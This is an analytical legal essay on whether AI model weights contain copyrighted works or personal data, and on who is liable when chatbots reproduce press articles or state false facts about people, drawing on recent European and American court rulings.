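Getty Images, a large picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*), and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced infringing pictures (Farmaki, 2025). Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported or dealt in an "article" that was an infringing copy.

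Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model could qualify even though it is software. The claim failed because she found that the weights did not contain Getty's photographs and never had. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but they were the product of learned patterns.

This is a fair description for the great majority of training images, but not for all of them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion, generated 175 million pictures from their captions, and recovered about 100 of the originals. But Getty's remaining claim did not depend on showing that the model had memorised any particular photograph.

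Getty relied instead on a rule in English law that an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model involved copying its photographs, and that this was enough even if the finished weights contained none of them. Taken literally, the argument could also cover a dictionary whose editors worked from pirated books but quoted nothing from them. It seems strange to call such a dictionary a copy, though accepting the argument would stop companies from avoiding British copyright law by training abroad.

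Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and still argues that an infringing copy needn't be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and the court appears not to have given judgment by early December. If Getty wins on this argument, the model's weights could be illegal in Britain even if no court finds that they store a photograph.

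The London and Munich decisions therefore conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court particular works that the model had output, while Justice Smith had no such evidence for the claim she had to decide. A photographer who could get a model to output her own picture might well succeed under the London reasoning.

### How easily must the work come out?

A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann propose in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that a model has memorised a work if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work. They argue that such a model is itself a copy in the legal sense, whether or not anyone asks it for the text.

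American law gives this view some support. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Extraction provides technical support, because if a prompt contains almost none of a book and the model produces the rest, the missing text must have been in the weights.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to be less strict, taking a functional approach that counts a model as containing a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Whether something is a copy when it might or might not produce the work is a new question in copyright law, and they find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful. They call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented the defendants in some of the American cases, including Meta and Anthropic,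 but had no clients as of July 2026.

Llama 3.1 70B can regenerate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few opening words, so the choice of test would make no difference for that book. The choice could matter a great deal for *The Da Vinci Code*, because the model seems to have memorised much more of it than anyone could practically extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition would cover at least the extractable part if a court considered that part substantial, but a court that required straightforward extraction might find no copy. Researchers could extract almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so a claim that the model contains that book would probably fail under either test.

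A test based on how easily text can be extracted also depends on who is prompting the model. Researchers extracted far more of *Beloved* with longer prompts, but it would be odd if the weights became a copy only once someone tried those prompts. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the product or the model alone. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after one chapter of *Harry Potter*. If such refusals count, a developer could keep a model from counting as a copy without changing its weights.

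The stricter definition also has a problem, because it relies on the word "possible". Some memorised passages are so unlikely to be output that no practical number of attempts would produce them. A court would have to set a limit on the number of attempts, and would then be measuring how hard the passage is to produce after all.

No American court has decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a "derivative work", or adaptation, of everything it trained on. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training was fair use, but those rulings concern the copies in the training corpus. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training and rejected its fair use defence, but also left open whether the weights were a copy under that law.

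### Patterns in the weights

Bonadio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training encodes statistical patterns and is not reproduction as such. The paper discloses funding from Google. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*, coauthor Guadamuz, who tested the dolphin question on five chatbots, also objects to treating training as direct copying. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues instead that training may involve reproduction under EU law.

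The capacity experiments support Bonadio and colleagues' view for most texts, but the extraction experiments show that training sometimes stores a whole book. "Patterns" is therefore a good description of what a model usually learns, but it doesn't justify the claim that no model ever contains a copy. The Munich court accepted that learning patterns is lawful analysis, but did not extend this to works the model had memorised.

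The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, could settle this in the dolphin case but probably won't. Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" in a subsection of his opinion, under a heading that states that using protected works for training involves reproducing them. He warns that on such hypothetical matters he sometimes offers "a provisional view only". According to the Court's press release, his general advice is that the text and data mining exception normally allows developers to train on protected works. If the Court agreed, the Munich court's suggestion that the risk of memorisation rules out the exception altogether would be hard to maintain. But Szpunar also advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. If it doesn't answer them, German courts will have no new ruling to follow.

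### Are there people's data in the weights?

European data protection law raises a similar question: whether a model's weights contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and gives them rights to have it corrected or erased. If the weights contain such information, people could demand changes to the model as well as to its answers.

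In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only abstract relationships between them, which do not refer to any particular person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a product's inputs and outputs, but not over the model inside it. Training on personal data must still comply with the law.

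The argument about tokens is weak, because software can turn tokens back into the original text. The argument about abstract relationships is better, but the evidence against the claim that models hold only patterns also counts against it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give the birth dates and employers of invented people from their weights, even though no single weight referred to anyone.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the training data about people from it, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means of obtaining the data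 that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This resembles the test that Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright, since both depend on what people can extract from the model. But the Board's threshold is much lower. A book that can be extracted only with great effort might not count as a copy, while a home address that is just as hard to extract could still prevent a model from counting as anonymous.

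Copyright and data protection law also need different experiments. Copyright protects a text's wording but not its facts, while the GDPR covers facts about a person however they are worded. GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero in a test for copied text, but a person's medical history retold in new words would still be personal data. Tests that look for 50 matching tokens therefore miss much of what the GDPR protects. Short facts are also easier to guess, so a fair test would ask the same questions about similar people who were not in the training data.

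In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), a case about comments with the writers' names replaced by codes, the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. By that reasoning, weights might contain personal data for the developer, who has the training corpus and knows what to ask for, but not for a company that only runs the model. The distinction may not help a chatbot provider much, because a user who types someone's full name into a question has often identified the person already.

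## Who is responsible for an answer, and does its source matter?

A company may be responsible for what its chatbot writes, whether or not the model's weights count as a copy of anything. Szpunar thinks the Court of Justice should concentrate on this responsibility in the dolphin case. His advice is mainly about text that a search adds to the model's context, because he sees no sign that Google trained on Like Company's articles.

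### Retrieved articles

According to Rijo, Like Company bases its claim only on the press publishers' right, not on copyright. EU law created this right in 2019 to give publishers control over how online services use their publications. The right protects how an article presents the facts. Anyone may repeat the facts themselves, because the right is meant to protect the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release.

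Szpunar would have judges ask whether the chatbot reached a retrieved article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. On Rijo's reading, a yes to either question can be enough for infringement, so a provider whose chatbot bypassed a paywall could infringe the right even if the answer contained only facts. Publishers also have the right to control whether others make their articles available to the public. A provider generally infringes that right if its chatbot's answers systematically reuse articles in this recognisable way.

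Google argued that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly license chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this and also thinks a paraphrase can infringe if it follows the article closely enough.

Like Company may still lose. Its site has no paywall, and Szpunar thinks the answer about Kozsó probably doesn't meet the test for infringement. Much of that answer was not in the article, so it contained little of the article's expression to recognise. Yet an answer with an invented pool could satisfy a reader's curiosity as well as an accurate one, and the site would lose the same visit. The test protects publishers from close retellings, but not from a fluent answer that gives the facts in new words. This gap results from keeping facts free to use, and it will mostly hurt sites that depend on short factual reports.

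Szpunar also had to decide whether the user or the provider carries out the reuse, since a user asks the question and software writes the answer. He would hold the provider responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. A service that sells news digests as a substitute for articles would probably meet the first condition. The provider of a general chatbot might avoid meeting the second by limiting how closely its answers can follow a page.

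The opinion does not bind the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since 3 November 2026, and the judges appear not to have ruled by early December. If they follow Szpunar, the source of an answer will matter a good deal, because his test starts from a chatbot that fetches an article, and he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. It is unclear how the test would apply to a model that reproduced the same article from its weights, although the publisher would lose a reader in either case.

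### Three ways to be wrong about a plumber

Publishers object to answers that follow a page too closely. People who sue over false statements usually have the opposite complaint.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a plumber called Anna Weber has a conviction for fraud, and she has none. The error could have arisen in any of these ways:

- **Invention:** the search found nothing relevant, and the model made up the conviction.
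- **Misreporting:** the search found a report about a different Anna Weber, and the model attached it to the plumber.
- **Repetition:** the search found a blog that falsely says the plumber is a convicted fraudster, and the model reported it accurately.

The harm to Weber is the same in each case. But she could sue the blogger too only if the model repeated a false statement the blogger had made.

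### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich court that heard the GEMA cases ruled on a mixture of these errors in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results. It appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview described the shop as known for dubious practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

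Google argued that it was only showing other people's information, as a search engine does. German courts generally hold a search engine liable only once it knows of an obvious violation, because nobody can check every page on the web in advance. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to the overview because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also check an overview without contacting any website owner, by comparing the text with the pages it was based on.

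The judges were also concerned that the publishers might have no remedy against anyone if Google were liable only for obvious violations. No website had made the invented claims, so there was no website owner to sue.

Google replied that users could follow the links and check. The court held that users' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

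Some of the claims, including one that the company ignored written enquiries, may have come from customers' reviews. Google lost on these claims too, although they were closer to repetition. They were so damaging that Google had to show they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough to show this. The court also held that Google had adopted the claims by putting them into words that the reviews did not contain. The ruling therefore leaves open what would happen if an overview quoted a false review exactly and made clear whose it was.

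The court issued an interim order requiring Google to stop most of the statements. Such an order does not require proof that Google was at fault. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had already issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers financed the campaign group Campact.

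### What the company knew

American defamation law depends much more on what the speaker knew. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had given ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the link and invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money.

*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling, explains why Walters lost. After both sides had gathered evidence, the Georgia court found that a reasonable reader would not have believed the claim in that context, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. His argument that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things was not enough.

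Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements its chatbot made from August to October 2025, many of which accuse him of serious crimes. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Starbuck says the chatbot also made up the sources it cited for them. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. To avoid dismissal under Delaware's rules, Starbuck only had to describe a claim that could possibly succeed, so she has not found that Google defamed him.

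Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. That standard is hard to apply to a sentence no employee had seen before a user received it, so earlier complaints matter. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the responsible staff could have acted but did nothing, he may have a case. Adams did not have the letters and could not tell what they contained.

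His weakest evidence is the chatbot's supposed admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Adams would not rule this out before seeing any evidence. But a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations or to a record of its developers' motives, so the admission may well be fictitious, like the crimes. Google's logs would be much better evidence of how many people received the statements.

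Neither American ruling depended on whether the words came from the model's weights or from a web page. But the source could affect what a company knew. If Weber sends a provider the address of the false blog post, the provider's staff know which page to exclude, and ignoring her would look reckless. They would have no such warning about a fabricated claim that appears only once.

### Does Section 230 cover a summary?

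American providers may have another defence. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames Weber, she can normally sue the user but not Meta. Section 230 doesn't protect a service that is itself responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information, because the law then counts the service as a provider too.

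Goldman, in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, describes an ordinary application of the rule, in which the court stressed that another user had created the material "entirely". An invented conviction is different because nobody outside the AI company provided it. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion of the Starbuck case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit without relying on Section 230. It argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice.

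Summaries of retrieved pages are a harder case. Search engines have long shown short extracts from the pages they find, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) a US appeals court protected Google over one of them. The extract had placed a man's name directly after words about indecency with a child, which came from an unrelated case. Google's software had shortened the text and run it together, but other people had written the words. A provider could argue that an AI summary is the same service in more fluent prose. Goldman also objects to the idea that Section 230 protects only passive "conduits". He was not writing about AI, but if he is right, a provider does not lose the protection merely by selecting and condensing pages.

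The opposing argument is that a model writes new sentences. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasts voice assistants that retrieve fixed answers with Meta's chatbot, which produces original text. If originality determines responsibility, even an accurate summary of the blog about Weber would be the provider's own speech.

A better test is who supplied the false part. The blogger did if a summary accurately repeats the blog, but the model did if it attached another woman's conviction to the plumber. American courts already use a similar test for other online content when they ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes it unlawful. Under this test, the source of a statement would determine who is responsible for it. The Munich court, by contrast, held Google responsible for claims it had reworded even if they began in somebody's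 review.

These rules also give providers a reason to describe the same technology in opposite ways. In Budapest it helped Google to say that most of the dolphin answer was invented, while in Munich it helped to say that overviews reflect what is on the web. Each description may be true of the answer in question, but a court shouldn't accept either without evidence. Rewording creates a similar conflict, because moving further from a page's wording makes the provider safer from claims by the page's publisher but also makes the statement more clearly the provider's own.

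### Control over the parts, or responsibility for the whole

One way to allocate responsibility is by control. Suppose the kettle company runs a support chatbot on another firm's model, and the chatbot gives a customer the wrong warranty period. Five parties might have contributed:

| Party | What it controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The texts it sells for training, and their accuracy | What the weights retain from them |
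| Developer of the model | The choice of training text, the training and the model's built-in safeguards | The documents a customer later connects |
| Deployer (the kettle company) | The standing instructions, the retrieval corpus, search settings, filters and warnings | What is in the weights |
| Owner of a retrieved website | What the page says, and whether to block bots | How the system selects and rewords passages |
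| User | The question, and any text pasted in with it | Almost everything else |

The argument for assigning responsibility according to control is that whoever could have prevented the error then answers for it. If the manual is out of date, the kettle company should correct it. If the model ignores a correct manual, the developer may be the only one able to improve the model, although the deployer could test the chatbot and turn it off.

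Bonadio and colleagues, whose research Google funded, argue that under EU copyright law users, not providers, are responsible for outputs that come from a model's learned parameters and retrieval mechanisms. This is reasonable for someone who pastes in a paywalled article and asks for a close imitation. It is much less reasonable for the person who asked about the dolphins, who chose neither the pages nor the model's wording and could not see what the search had returned. If responsibility follows control, most of it should fall on the provider.

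Assigning responsibility by control is also difficult when several parties share control. The kettle company could blame the model's weights while the developer blames the manual. If the weights and the manual contained the same error, each firm could say that the customer would have received the wrong answer anyway. A customer who had to prove the source of the error before suing would often fail for lack of evidence.

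Alternatively, the provider could be responsible for the whole system. It chose the parts, presents a single answer under its own name, and is best placed to test how the parts work together. It can then use its contracts to recover money from the developer or data supplier. Google both develops and deploys Gemini, so there is little responsibility to divide in its case.

This rule has its own drawbacks. A small company may lack the means to inspect the model it rents and the bargaining power to make the developer share the risk. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible. The judges noted that Google had offered nothing to support this, but the worry is more plausible when the AI repeats a false claim from a source than when it invents one. A provider can check a summary against the retrieved pages fairly easily. Checking whether the pages themselves are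 true would require investigating the facts behind them, which is why German law spares search engines that duty.

On balance, the provider should be liable to the injured person for inventions and misreporting, regardless of which component failed. When an answer accurately repeats a claim and clearly attributes it, a duty to act after a complaint seems enough. The source would still matter when the companies divide the compensation between them and when a court decides what has to change. Excluding the blog from search would stop the system from repeating it, but would not stop the model from inventing a criminal conviction from its weights.

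### The records

Finding the source would be much easier if someone had kept the right records:

| Record | What it helps to show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The full context, including retrieved passages and standing instructions | What the model had in front of it | Deployer, or the developer if it runs the service |
| Search queries, results and copies of the pages at the time | Whether a page was available, and whether the system cut or skipped it | Deployer or its search supplier |
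| Model version and settings | Which model to rerun, and how | Developer and deployer |
| The answer before and after filtering | Whether a filter changed it | Deployer, or the developer if it runs the filter |
| Training corpus and its sources | Whether the model could have learned the claim | Developer and data suppliers |
| Website access logs | Which bots visited, when, and whether a block was in place | Site owner |
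| Saved conversations and screenshots | What the user asked and saw | User |

With the first three, an expert could run the model again with and without the retrieved pages. Even without a rerun, a log of the context can rule out some explanations. If no page in the log mentions a pool, the model didn't get its claim about a pool from a retrieved page. Website logs are less conclusive, because a search engine may use a copy of the page it made weeks earlier.

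A person who complains usually has only the last item in the table. The Munich publishers proved their case with emailed copies of the overviews and a printout of the search results. Google answered that it did not know whether those overviews had appeared. The court doubted that Google could plead ignorance of its own product's output, but did not have to decide this because it found the copies convincing. By then, Google's system was producing different text for the same search.

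If Starbuck's suit continues, he can demand documents from Google, which might show who received the statements, what warnings they saw and who read his letters. When records are missing, judges can draw inferences, as Szpunar did when he presumed that Gemini had retrieved Like Company's articles. A stronger rule would place the burden of proving where a statement came from on the company that could have kept a log. The Munich court applied a similar rule to truth, requiring Google to substantiate the most damaging claims.

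According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar also considers that a member state may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out payment for their articles. The information must be limited to what is necessary, and the publishers must keep it confidential. It might show how often a service used a newspaper's articles, but the duty is about payment and would not necessarily reveal what a particular answer was based on.

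Keeping every log would put users' privacy at risk, because the context often contains people's medical worries, work documents and private quarrels. When a New York judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, OpenAI objected that this would harm its users' privacy. A provider could delete logs after a few weeks unless someone complains about an answer. That would work for a person who discovers a false statement quickly, but it would have been little use for the question about the dolphins, since the court papers don't even give the date someone asked it.
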